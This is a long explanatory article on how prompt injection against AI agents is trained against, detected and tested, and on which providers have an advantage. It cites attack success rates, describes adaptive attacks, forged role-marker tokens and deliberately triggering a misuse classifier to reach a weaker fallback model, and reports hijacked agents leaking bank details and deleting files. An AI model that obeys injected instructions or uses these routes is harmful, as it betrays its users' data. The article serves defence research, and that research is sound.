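The best-documented work outside the large companies comes from the University of California, Berkeley, partly in collaboration with Meta. Sizhe Chen and David Wagner are authors on all of it. In the first method, *StruQ* (2024), a program in front of the model puts the trusted prompt and the untrusted data into separate, marked fields, and training teaches the model to follow instructions only in the prompt field. *May I have your Attention?* (2025), a paper on breaking such defences, explains that the program also removes special tokens from the data so that an attacker can't forge the markers.

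StruQ trains on inputs that contain an injection and makes the right answer more likely. If x is the input and y_w the right answer, the loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

L = −log p(y_w | x).

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argue that this leaves out half of the lesson. A language model can produce an astronomical number of different answers, so making one of them more likely does little to make a particular wrong one less likely. SecAlign therefore shows the model a wrong answer as well, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method for fitting models to human preferences. Its loss is

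L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

The preferred answer y_w responds to the real instruction, and the rejected answer y_l obeys the injected one. The model in training gives an answer y with probability π_θ(y | x), and a frozen copy made before this training began gives it with probability π_ref(y | x). Each fraction measures how far training has raised or lowered the chance of an answer. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, which scales the difference, is 0.1.

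One training pair begins with a request for a Python function and the data "Determine whether a number is prime." The software takes a question from an unrelated sample, whether dinosaurs exist, and adds it to the end of the data. The preferred answer is the code for the function, and the rejected answer is that dinosaurs are extinct. Both answers are already in the dataset, so nobody has to write or label anything.

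The table gives invented log-probabilities for the two answers to show how the loss behaves. A log-probability closer to zero means a more likely answer.

| | Function (preferred) | Dinosaurs (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, injection present | −12 | −10 |
| Later in training, injection present | −10 | −48 |
| Before training, injection removed | −10 | −48 |

At the start, the model is more likely to give the dinosaur answer. Training has changed nothing yet, so both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69. Later, the logarithm for the preferred answer has risen to 2 and the one for the rejected answer has fallen to −38. The number inside σ, called the margin, is now 0.1 × (2 + 38) = 4, and the loss has fallen to about 0.02. Nearly all of the improvement came from making the rejected answer less likely, which StruQ's loss doesn't directly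 reward.

The real measurements show the same pattern. On Llama-7B, an early open-weight model from Meta, the average log-probability of the rejected answers fell to about −140 with StruQ and −300 with SecAlign. The strongest computer-optimised attacks succeeded 27% and 45% of the time on two other open-weight models trained with StruQ, and 1% and 8% of the time on the same models trained with SecAlign.

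SecAlign's training examples always put the injection at the end of the data, and larger models learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. This is a problem in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools to carry out a user's tasks, because the last instruction is often the user's own request. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that Llama 3.3 70B completed 60% of the ordinary tasks before SecAlign training and 6% after it. A test of security alone would have missed this drop, because a model that does nothing is hard to hijack.

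Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the beginning of the data. It also takes both answers in each pair from the model itself before training, whereas SecAlign used answers from an old OpenAI model. When the researchers used GPT-5's better answers instead, the trained model followed injections far more often on several tests. They attribute this to some of the training going into imitating GPT-5's style. Meta-SecAlign does well against fixed lists of attacks, but adaptive attacks still break it most of the time.

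### Stronger attacks and a different reference

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, published in October, blame that weakness partly on the loss. DPO keeps the trained model close to the frozen copy, which is sensible when the copy behaves well. Here the copy has just read an injection and is inclined to obey it. SecPO makes one change, which is to give the frozen copy the same input with the injection removed:

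L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x_clean)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x_clean)] ).

In the table, this means comparing the model with the third row instead of the first. Later in training, the model gives the two answers the same probabilities that the frozen copy gives them without the injection. The margin is then 0 under SecPO, compared with 4 under SecAlign. How strongly a pair pushes the model is proportional to σ(−margin), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.02 at a margin of 4. At this point, the pair has little further effect on the model under SecAlign but still a strong one under SecPO. The difference is greatest for pairs in which the injection had the most effect on the original model.

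SecPO also trains on stronger attacks. In each round, one language model proposes eight injections for a training example, the model in training responds to them, and another language model scores the results. After 30 rounds, or 240 tries, the best injection goes into the training set. When Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, was trained with Meta-SecAlign, an adaptive attacker with 800 tries per task succeeded on 93.7% of tasks. Adding the stronger attacks lowered this to 60.9%, and changing the loss as well lowered it to 13.3%. General usefulness stayed about the same.

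A related method, *SecOPD* (2026), trains the model on its own answers, with more detailed feedback. A different adaptive attack on the same Qwen model succeeded 9.0% of the time with SecOPD, compared with 94.0% with Meta-SecAlign.

Meta-SecAlign and SecPO assume an honest user, so they offer no protection against direct injection. They also assume that the surrounding software correctly labels untrusted text with a new role that the researchers add to the chat template.

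### Why large providers have an advantage

The published methods are simple enough for any competent developer to use, but the attacks to train on are harder to get. In the three-week competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Each partner laboratory receives the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones, while the British and American government AI institutes receive all of them. The public gets the software for running the tests and 95 attacks on Qwen, about 1% of the successful ones, chosen because they worked on no closed model. This is presumably meant to keep the other attacks from criminals, but it also means that outside developers can train only on attacks that the leading models already resist.

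Dziemian and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta among the laboratories that helped design the competition. They don't name DeepSeek, Moonshot (the developer of Kimi) or Alibaba, though competitors attacked models from all three. If these companies were left out, OpenAI can study successful attacks on Kimi that Moonshot has never seen. The list doesn't divide neatly between developers of hosted and open-weight models, since it omits Google and xAI but includes Meta, which has published the weights of its Llama models.

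Training an attacker like GPT-Red is also expensive. OpenAI used about as much computing power for it as for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models, and it keeps GPT-Red private. Chen, Peng and colleagues consider it almost infeasible for anyone outside the leading laboratories to train an attacker alongside the defender in this way. The work also has to be repeated, and OpenAI has used forerunners of GPT-Red on successive models since GPT-5.2, according to its paper, or GPT-5.3, according to its announcement. A provider that finds a new kind of attack can train against it and give all its users a more resistant model within months, whereas anyone who downloaded a model has the old version until they replace it.

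Some of this advantage is shrinking. The SecPO run on Llama 3.1 8B took 18 hours on 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which a university could manage. The researchers released the attacks from that run, and training the larger Qwen model on them, without generating new ones, took seven hours on eight chips. They also released an adaptive attacker that can test a model on 80 agent tasks, with up to 800 tries at each, for less than $200. OpenAI has published the IH-Challenge tasks and grading programs. A developer of open-weight models could use all of these before its next release.

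Most of these advantages don't depend on hosting, because any resistance a model gains in training is part of its weights. Large providers are ahead because they have more examples of attacks, more computing power and more practice, and most of them choose to keep their best models on their own servers.

### What open-weight developers disclose

A developer can publish a model's weights without saying how it trained them. Meta-SecAlign raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on ordinary AgentDojo tasks from 59.8% to 84.5%, although it was meant only to keep the score from falling. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues found that the original model often failed to produce a usable tool call or got stuck in loops, and that their training fixed both problems. They couldn't identify the cause because they didn't know the details of Llama's earlier training, even though three of the four researchers had positions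 at Meta.

The word "undefended" in these papers can also mislead. Chen, Peng and colleagues use it for Qwen3.6-27B as Alibaba released it, meaning only that they had not yet applied their own training. Alibaba may well have included some training against injection, but if it did, the effect was limited, since a fixed set of attacks on AgentDojo still succeeded 27% of the time.

A prospective user of Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek, Mistral or Nvidia's Nemotron would therefore learn rather little from reading in a model card that the developer trained against injection. It would help to know whether the attacks adapted to the model during training, because Meta-SecAlign does badly against attackers who adapt and SecPO does much better. The user also needs to know which role's instructions the model learned to ignore. If it learned to ignore instructions under the tool label, but the user's own software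 pastes web pages into the user's message, the training may give very little protection.

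## Safeguards that providers run around hosted models

In a hosted product, software around the model adds to the protection that the model's training provides. It checks what the model reads and tries to do, and it stays on the provider's servers. Anthropic has described its version in unusual detail. Its auto mode, a setting in the coding agent Claude Code and later in most Claude apps, approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user.

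### From a web page to an action

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug, and the agent opens a web page where a stranger has written an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an injection detector, which Anthropic calls a probe, that scans the page before it reaches the model. If the page looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the detector leaves the text in place and adds a warning to distrust it and keep to what the user asked for. The attack can still work if the detector misses it or the model disregards the warning.

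The model then reads the page. If its training does not stop it from following the injected instructions, the agent tries to run a command that sends the passwords.

The agent can read and search files without a check, because that changes nothing, and can edit files inside the project, because the programmer can review the edits later. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools go to an action classifier, a second model that decides whether to allow them. The classifier first makes a quick decision, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If it decides to block, it considers the action again with step-by-step reasoning.

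The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the tool results so that injected text can't influence the classifier, and the agent's own explanations so that a hijacked agent can't justify its actions to it. In the example, the classifier never receives the web page, but sending passwords to an outside address doesn't fit a request to fix a bug. However, the classifier can't tell where a detail came from. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent tries to cancel a job with a particular number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the number or invented it.

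When the safeguard blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it brings in the user. If no user is present, the program stops.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The quick filter alone missed fewer of each (1.8% and 6.6%) but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, which would make the agent very annoying to use.

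An attack that needs no suspicious action gets past the classifier. One example is the workshop announcement with the wrong time, from Gong and colleagues, where the damage is in the text of the answer. An injection that made the agent write a security flaw into the project's code would also get through, because the classifier doesn't check edits inside the project. Only the detector, the model's training or a careful reader could stop either attack.

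### Asking the user

Before auto mode, Claude Code asked the user to approve each risky action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests.

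A controlled study gives better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and once in each session replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They might have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects.

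Confirmation probably works better when the software asks for it rarely. The same users who approve 97% of single actions reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work.

### When a second layer helps

Suppose a detector misses a share m₁ of attacks, and the action classifier misses a share m₂ of the attacks that got past the detector. The share that gets past both is

m₁ × m₂.

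If each layer misses 10% of all attacks and the misses are independent, m₂ is also 10%, and 1% of attacks get through. If both layers miss exactly the same attacks, m₂ is 100%, and 10% get through, so the second layer adds nothing.

The study of testers allows a rough check of this on real data. Auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. People rejected only six of those, or about 5%, compared with nearly 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked. The commands that got past auto mode were also harder for people to spot, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to just 89.6%.

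Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 states that an attack would have to defeat the detector and the action classifier "independently". An attack that ends in a checked action must get past both, but their failures aren't necessarily statistically independent. Hiding tool results from the classifier helps, because wording that fools the detector can't directly fool the classifier. The layers can still fail together when the injected instruction resembles ordinary work. If the instruction is to send a report to a plausible-looking colleague, the detector is less likely to flag it, the model is more likely to follow it, and the classifier is less likely to distinguish it from what the user wanted.

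### Results with the safeguards on and off

Anthropic's September card reports several tests with and without safeguards. In the coding and computer-use tests, the attacker was Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that revises its attacks in response to the model's behaviour. Before making 200 attempts at each scenario, Shade had trained on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. Few real attackers could practise on the exact task. The only safeguard in these tests was the detector. The browser test used attacks developed against the older Claude Opus 4.7, with ten attempts per scenario. Its safeguard was auto mode, which includes both the detector and the action classifier. All figures in the table are for models with extended reasoning on.

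| Test | Model | ASR, safeguards off | ASR, safeguards on | Scenarios broken, off | Scenarios broken, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attacker | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
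| | Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Computer use | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| | Opus 5 | 0.18% | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 1.46% | 4 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Browser | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| | Opus 5 | 2.09% | 0% | 7 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 0% | 2 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

The detector stopped 78% of the first coding attacker's otherwise successful attacks on Fable 5.1 and 85% of those on Opus 5. The attacker still succeeded at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios with Fable 5.1 and 11 of the 40 with Opus 5.

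The stronger attacker had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. It broke Opus 5 in every scenario even with the detector on, although the detector stopped four in five of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. For Sonnet 5, the detector stopped only about one in five. One likely explanation is that Sonnet 5 already resists the blatant attacks a detector catches best, so the attacks that still work on it are mostly ones the detector also misses. If so, adding a detector to a resistant model prevents fewer attacks than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest.

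In the computer-use test, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 failed too rarely (two and five times out of 2,800 attempts) to show whether the detector had an effect. It helped the older Fable 5 only a little, lowering the attack success rate from 2.50% to 1.93%. Results were similar earlier in the year, when VentureBeat reported that safeguards lowered Claude Opus 4.6's attack success rate at 200 attempts through a graphical interface from 78.6% to 57.1%.

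The zeros in the browser test look much better, but Anthropic didn't adapt the attacks to the safeguards. It replayed attacks selected because they had worked on Opus 4.7, so the test shows how well auto mode stops good attacks designed for something else. An attacker who could study auto mode might do better.

Trajectory Labs, a testing firm that Anthropic commissioned, got a similar result with 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed 19.03% of the time in its coding agent Codex with full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, Codex's counterpart to auto mode. Anthropic's models failed only 0.09% of the time without safeguards, so nearly all of their lead over Sol came from the models, although Anthropic cites the result as evidence for auto mode. The attacks had also been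 developed on Opus 4.7, which may have made them easier for its successors to resist than for another company's model. The test left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions, and OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

Within weeks of the announcement, Johann Rehberger got past auto mode in about 80% of his trials, according to Willison (2026). Willison later agreed with a reader that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a malicious instruction but ran hostile code without recognising it. The distinction affects how the attack is counted in statistics, but it makes little difference to the person whose computer runs the code.

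### A safeguard that made injection easier

Although Fable 5.1 is more capable than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, it did worse against the first coding attacker because of another safeguard. Fable has misuse classifiers that are meant to detect users seeking help with hacking or biological weapons. When the hacking classifier flags a request, Anthropic's software sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, which answers instead.

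This classifier often flags coding tasks that contain an injection as hacking. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1, and attacks on those requests succeeded 9.77% of the time. Fable 5.1 answered the other 369 requests, and none of the attacks on those succeeded. With the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests, and roughly nine in ten of the attacks on those succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests, and again no attacks succeeded.

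This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks that went to Opus 4.8, since the classifier may have diverted the more dangerous ones. Shade had also practised on earlier Claude models, so its attacks may have suited Opus 4.8 especially well. In Gray Swan's separate benchmark of recycled competition attacks, the fallback made no difference. But the browser test again suggests that the older model was more vulnerable. Sessions fell back to Opus 4.8 in 11% of attempts, which accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks.

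A user who chose Fable 5.1 for its resistance to injection could therefore get only Opus 4.8's resistance on coding tasks that are under attack. An attacker who knew this might try to trigger the misuse classifier deliberately to face the weaker model. The injection detector still checks tool results in such a session, and with it on, the first attacker's success rate fell to 2.05%. Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers interact.

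Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, should send fewer requests to the older model, Opus 4.8. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. Requests that are still blocked go to Opus 4.8, so an injection that looks like hacking can still reach that model. Using a newer fallback model would address the problem more directly. Anthropic does this for biology, where blocked requests go to Opus 5.

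### Google, Microsoft and OpenAI

Google's safeguards for its Gemini app resemble Anthropic's but include more fixed rules. *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* gives the example of a user who asks why an electricity bill was so high. Gemini searches the user's email, opens the utility's website and analyses old statements. Classifiers scan the emails and pages for injections before this material reaches the planner, the model that decides what to do. Gemini opens websites and runs code in an isolated virtual machine on Google's servers, where hostile code can damage less than it could on the user's own computer.

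Google assumes that its detectors will miss some attacks, so software outside the model limits which links Gemini may open and where it may send information. These limits don't depend on recognising an injection, but they have to cover every route by which data could leave, and the EchoLeak attack got past a similar restriction at Microsoft.

Before Google's Gemini changes anything on a website or in a connected app, an "Action Safety Agent" compares the exact action proposed with the user's request and the steps taken so far. It can require the user's confirmation even if the user has told Gemini always to allow that tool. A separate check called Policy Guardian examines shell commands and file edits, using fixed rules for routine ones and a language model for doubtful ones. When Gemini reaches a sign-in page, it hands the browser to the user, who types the password without Gemini seeing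 it. The description gives no attack success rates, so it doesn't show how well these safeguards work.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists several Microsoft defenses, including hardened system prompts, spotlighting (which sets untrusted text apart), and Prompt Shields, a detection service that works with Microsoft's security software. It also describes FIDES, a system Microsoft developed for agents. FIDES uses information flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts what the software may do with it, so it doesn't rely on detecting attacks. An agent that has read a stranger's email could, for instance, lose the ability to send confidential files until the user approves. Such restrictions can prevent certain leaks whatever the model does, but they also block some legitimate tasks, since many useful tasks combine outside text with private data.

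OpenAI has Auto-review in Codex and a confirmation policy for its dots. The drop from 19.03% to 5.83% in the Trajectory Labs test gives some idea of how much protection Auto-review adds to Codex, at least in the July version.

### What API customers get

Most of these safeguards are built into products, and a business that rents only the model may have few of them. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans. It remained optional for Enterprise customers and for anyone using Claude Code through the API or a cloud company such as Amazon. Anthropic planned to make it the default for them within a month, but in late October it was still promising Enterprise administrators an email before the change. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs the detector whether or not auto mode is on. As The Decoder pointed out about an earlier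 score of zero in Anthropic's browser tests, the result holds only with auto mode on in certain products.

A programmer who builds a new agent on the API has to arrange most of these safeguards separately, because the action classifier and the screens on which users approve actions are part of Anthropic's products. Gray Swan ran its benchmark on Claude models with the misuse classifiers but without the injection detector, which is probably closer to what such a programmer gets. For a custom agent that uses Opus 5, the relevant result against the stronger coding attacker is then 90.93% rather than 18.21%, unless the programmer adds a detector. Someone who runs a local model could also add one.

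An API default may reduce the fallback problem. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, when a misuse classifier flags a request through the Messages API, Anthropic blocks it unless the developer has turned on the fallback. A blocked request interrupts the work, but it can't lead to a successful attack on Opus 4.8. Developers who turn on the fallback to keep their agents running also expose them to the older model's weaknesses.

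### Logs, fixes and bans

Checks on single requests miss attacks spread across many requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Each request may have looked harmless by itself. Finding such a pattern requires records of the requests, but many companies that handle sensitive data have contracts under which Anthropic keeps none.

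Anthropic addresses this by letting these customers store the records in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys, an option that entered public beta in November. Automated systems search the records for patterns of deliberate misuse and for agents that go beyond what their users intended, which would include some hijacked agents. The systems then send the customer's security team a report that leaves out the prompts and responses. This can limit the damage from a long attack, but it can't recall an email that an agent has already sent.

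Providers also use records to improve their detectors. According to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*, Anthropic began keeping users' data for 30 days when it released Fable 5 in June, to detect new attacks and reduce false alarms. Google turns its red team's discoveries into automated tests that run continuously. For auto mode, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic attacks that had worked, and Anthropic used them to improve the action classifier. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had withheld. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Overall, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%.

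A provider can change these safeguards without retraining the model, and all its customers get the change at once, as they did when Microsoft fixed EchoLeak. For known attacks, this is an advantage over software that each user has to update, but it doesn't protect the first victims of an unknown attack.

Providers can also close the accounts of people who repeatedly attack their systems. This works against direct injection, where the attacker has to log in, and it makes practising attacks on a hosted model riskier. It hardly affects someone who plants an instruction in a web page, because the attack runs through the victim's account.

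### False alarms, delay and opacity

Even with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, most of a classifier's blocks can be mistakes, because harmless actions vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose that ten of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, and that the classifier catches 83% of them, as in Anthropic's test on real cases. It would then block about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, so five in six blocks would be mistakes. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a block, and counts this as evidence that the classifier is working. It may be, but if each session had 25 checked actions, false alarms alone would produce about the same figure.

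Most false alarms in auto mode lead to a single retry, but some are more harmful. In a few of Rehberger's trials, the agent detected the hostile program and tried to run a command that would have stopped it, but auto mode blocked the command.

The misuse classifiers have annoyed customers more. Anthropic admitted that Fable 5's classifiers were too aggressive at launch, and it reduced them sharply in Fable 5.1. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his customers wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). A provider that loses customers over false alarms has a reason to loosen its safeguards, regardless of the effect on security.

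Each check also takes time and computing power. Anthropic reduces the delay by letting most actions through after the quick first answer. It no longer charges Claude Code subscribers for the extra tokens, but programmers have to pay for any checks they build themselves.

Customers can't always tell which safeguards are running. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard, unrelated to injection, that secretly made the model less useful to people suspected of building competing models. After protests, Anthropic made it visible and apologised for what it called the wrong trade-off, in a statement to Wired that Willison quotes. Testers have a similar difficulty. Gray Swan tests other companies' models through their public interfaces, which Anthropic notes may or may not include extra safeguards, so a low attack success rate could come from the model or from those safeguards.

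## What the system prompt and the local set-up contribute

The evidence only partly supports the idea that local models resist injection less well because their system prompts are weaker. A few lines of rules stop many ordinary attacks, even on small open-weight models, but they stop very few attacks that someone has revised to get past them. Anyone who runs a local model can write a good system prompt or copy someone else's, whereas a provider's classifiers stay on its servers. Other parts of a local set-up, especially the way the software handles marker tokens, can matter as much as the prompt.

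### What a defensive prompt can do

The simplest defence is to state in the system prompt whose instructions count, for example that the agent must never obey anything written in an email. The software can also mark untrusted text by putting delimiters around every tool result. Another method, called sandwiching, repeats the user's task after the untrusted text, so that it is the last instruction in the input.

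The system prompt enters the same sequence of tokens as the attack. A permission check stops an employee from opening the payroll mailbox whatever the model does, but a rule in the prompt works only if the model follows it. That depends on how well the developer trained the model to rank its instructions by priority, so the same prompt can protect some models much better than others.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such rules help. It tested several defences on five models, using 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents had proved especially vulnerable. With no defence, 58.2% of the attacks succeeded. Explicit instructions against injection lowered this to 14.3%, and delimiters alone to 25.7%. With either of two separate classifiers made for screening chat messages, about 44% still succeeded. With the explicit instructions, Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model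 small enough to run on a laptop, had the lowest attack success rate, at 1.4%.

The instructions also changed how well the agents did their ordinary tasks. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's task completion score rose by 42 points, perhaps because it no longer abandoned the user's task for the attacker's. Gemma 3 12B's score fell by 17 points, so anyone who copies a prompt written for another model should check that the agent can still do its ordinary tasks.

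Few experiments change only the system prompt. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) compared five ways of explaining the same delimiters to a model. The best, which clearly defined where the user's input began and ended, let through 21% of attacks, and the worst let through 46%. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) tried 100 system prompts on one small model, but tested them against jailbreaks rather than prompt injection.

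Dave Fisher, who runs a one-man alignment company, tested open-weight models and posted the results on the forum LessWrong in 2026. Agent frameworks use a one-line instruction to treat tool output as data. Adding it barely changed how often the models complied with the attacks (97% before, 99% after). A five-clause policy reduced compliance to roughly half.

Many of Fisher's attacks imitated role markers, which may explain why the rules helped much less than in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. A rule about tool output protects a model only if the model recognises the text as tool output, and imitated markers are meant to make the text look like a message from the user.

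### Prompts under adaptive attack

Nguyen and colleagues used a fixed list of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested attacks that adapt to the defence. The team, with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero.

Two of the twelve, sandwiching and spotlighting, were prompt-based defences against injection. Spotlighting relies on delimiters. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, attack success rates were as low as 1%. The researchers then ran an automated search in which a language model proposed variations on an injection and each round started from the best-scoring ones so far. This raised the attack success rate above 95% for both defences. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people also found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and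 178 on sandwiching.

One of the attacks that beat sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a validation step that had to be completed before the user's request. Repeating the user's request does not help here, because the model treats the validation step as part of that request.

Other kinds of defence did about as badly. Attacks on Meta-SecAlign, the trained defence from Berkeley and Meta, succeeded 2% of the time when they were fixed and 96% when attackers could adapt them. Three of four injection detectors let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. These results are a reason to distrust any test that uses a fixed list of attacks, but they don't show that prompts are worse than the alternatives. The attackers had far more tries and feedback than a stranger who sends one email. A few lines of rules in the system prompt are well worth having against crude injections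 sent to thousands of inboxes, but they probably offer little protection against someone who has practised on a copy of the same agent.

### Two OpenClaw agents

The best-known argument for simple prompts comes from a public challenge in early 2026. Fernando Irarrázaval gave an agent called Fiu an email address and a file of secrets, and invited people to make it leak the file. Fiu used Claude Opus 4.6 and ran on OpenClaw, software that connects a model of the user's choice to email, chat apps and other services. About 15 lines of rules forbade it to reveal the file, or to run commands, change its own files or send data out because of something in an email. Willison (2026) reports that about 6,000 attempts all failed, and that they cost $500 in tokens and got the agent's Google account suspended.

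Only its instructions stopped Fiu from answering its attackers. According to the challenge's website, run by Irarrázaval, who goes by cucho (2026) on Twitter, the agent was able to send email but had instructions not to do so without its owner's approval.

This is a good result for the model and the prompt together, but it can't show how much each contributed, because every email went to the same model with the same rules. Separating the two would have required running Opus 4.6 without the rules and a weaker model with them. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, written after the first 4,000 emails, Irarrázaval (2026) says that simple instructions work, but also that the model's strength is probably why nobody succeeded. He lists testing weaker models among the things he would do differently.

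The conditions also favoured the defender. Most people made one-shot attempts, and few got a reply they could learn from. After a few hundred attacks, the agent began to skip emails as probable injections. Around the 500th, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. An agent that gets one malicious email in a week of ordinary mail has no such warning. The rules also named the file the attackers wanted, and operators seldom know in advance what attackers will target.

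The 6,000 attempts were not independent, and most of the attackers were amateurs, so the results don't show that the true success rate is below about 0.05%, as independent attempts would. Anthropic's attacks on the same model in February succeeded far more often, although they came through a graphical interface. Willison still advises against using such an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage.

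A journalist who used the same software with a local model had a very different experience. Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026) describes how he installed OpenClaw on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, with a throwaway email account and some fake documents. The model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, ran on his old gaming PC. The agent had to summarise an unread email every five minutes, and its instructions listed only the steps of that task.

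He then emailed the agent from an unknown address, asking for some bank details. The agent searched his documents, found a fake bank statement and sent it back. Later emails got it to delete the whole folder and to download and run a script, and it never raised a concern.

The two cases differ in both the model and the rules, so the local model's much worse result can't be attributed to the model alone. The journalist's tests of hosted models are more useful because he kept the task the same. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, sent the bank details and ran commands just as readily as Qwen3. GPT-5-Nano read the documents but asked for confirmation before going further. Two of Google's Gemini Flash models would not delete files or run scripts without confirmation, though they did search for the bank documents before he hit a usage limit.

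A weaker prompt can't explain those differences, and neither can hosting, since one of the hosted models did as badly as the local one. However, he tried only a handful of emails and never gave Qwen3 any rules against injection. Nguyen and colleagues' result for Qwen3-4B suggests that a few lines of such rules might have stopped emails as crude as his.

### Default prompts and flattened templates

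Someone who installs a local model may never write a system prompt, or may keep a default that only describes the model as a helpful assistant. The difference between 58.2% and 14.3% in Nguyen and colleagues' tests is the closest thing to a measurement of how much this weakens an agent's resistance. A programmer who uses a hosted model through an API can do the same.

Local software can also put a good prompt in the wrong place. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) describes how some local serving software flattens a conversation with several roles into one user message. The operator's rules end up in that message, while the real system message contains a generic sentence. An injected instruction then has the same rank as the rules. Even a model that had learned the instruction hierarchy perfectly could not tell which text should take priority, because the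 role labels are gone.

Using a chat template meant for another model probably does similar harm. Hugging Face warns that the wrong markers hurt general performance. They presumably weaken resistance to injection too, because the model learned to rank its instructions from inputs that used its own markers. The problem is easy to miss, since the model may still answer ordinary questions passably.

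### Marker tokens that the software fails to break up

*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that vLLM, a common program for serving open-weight models, doesn't break up forged markers in web pages and emails into ordinary tokens by default. If an attacker writes a marker's characters in a tool result, the model receives the same special token that begins a genuine message.

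To measure the effect, they built attacks in which a forged marker closed the tool result and others opened a new system message containing the attacker's instruction. They ran each attack twice with the same text, once with the markers as special tokens and once with the markers split into ordinary tokens. The table gives the results for 400 cases per model in which the attacker wanted a harmful tool call. The last column gives results for the same injection with role labels written in plain words.

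| Model | Special tokens | Same text, ordinary tokens | Plain role labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
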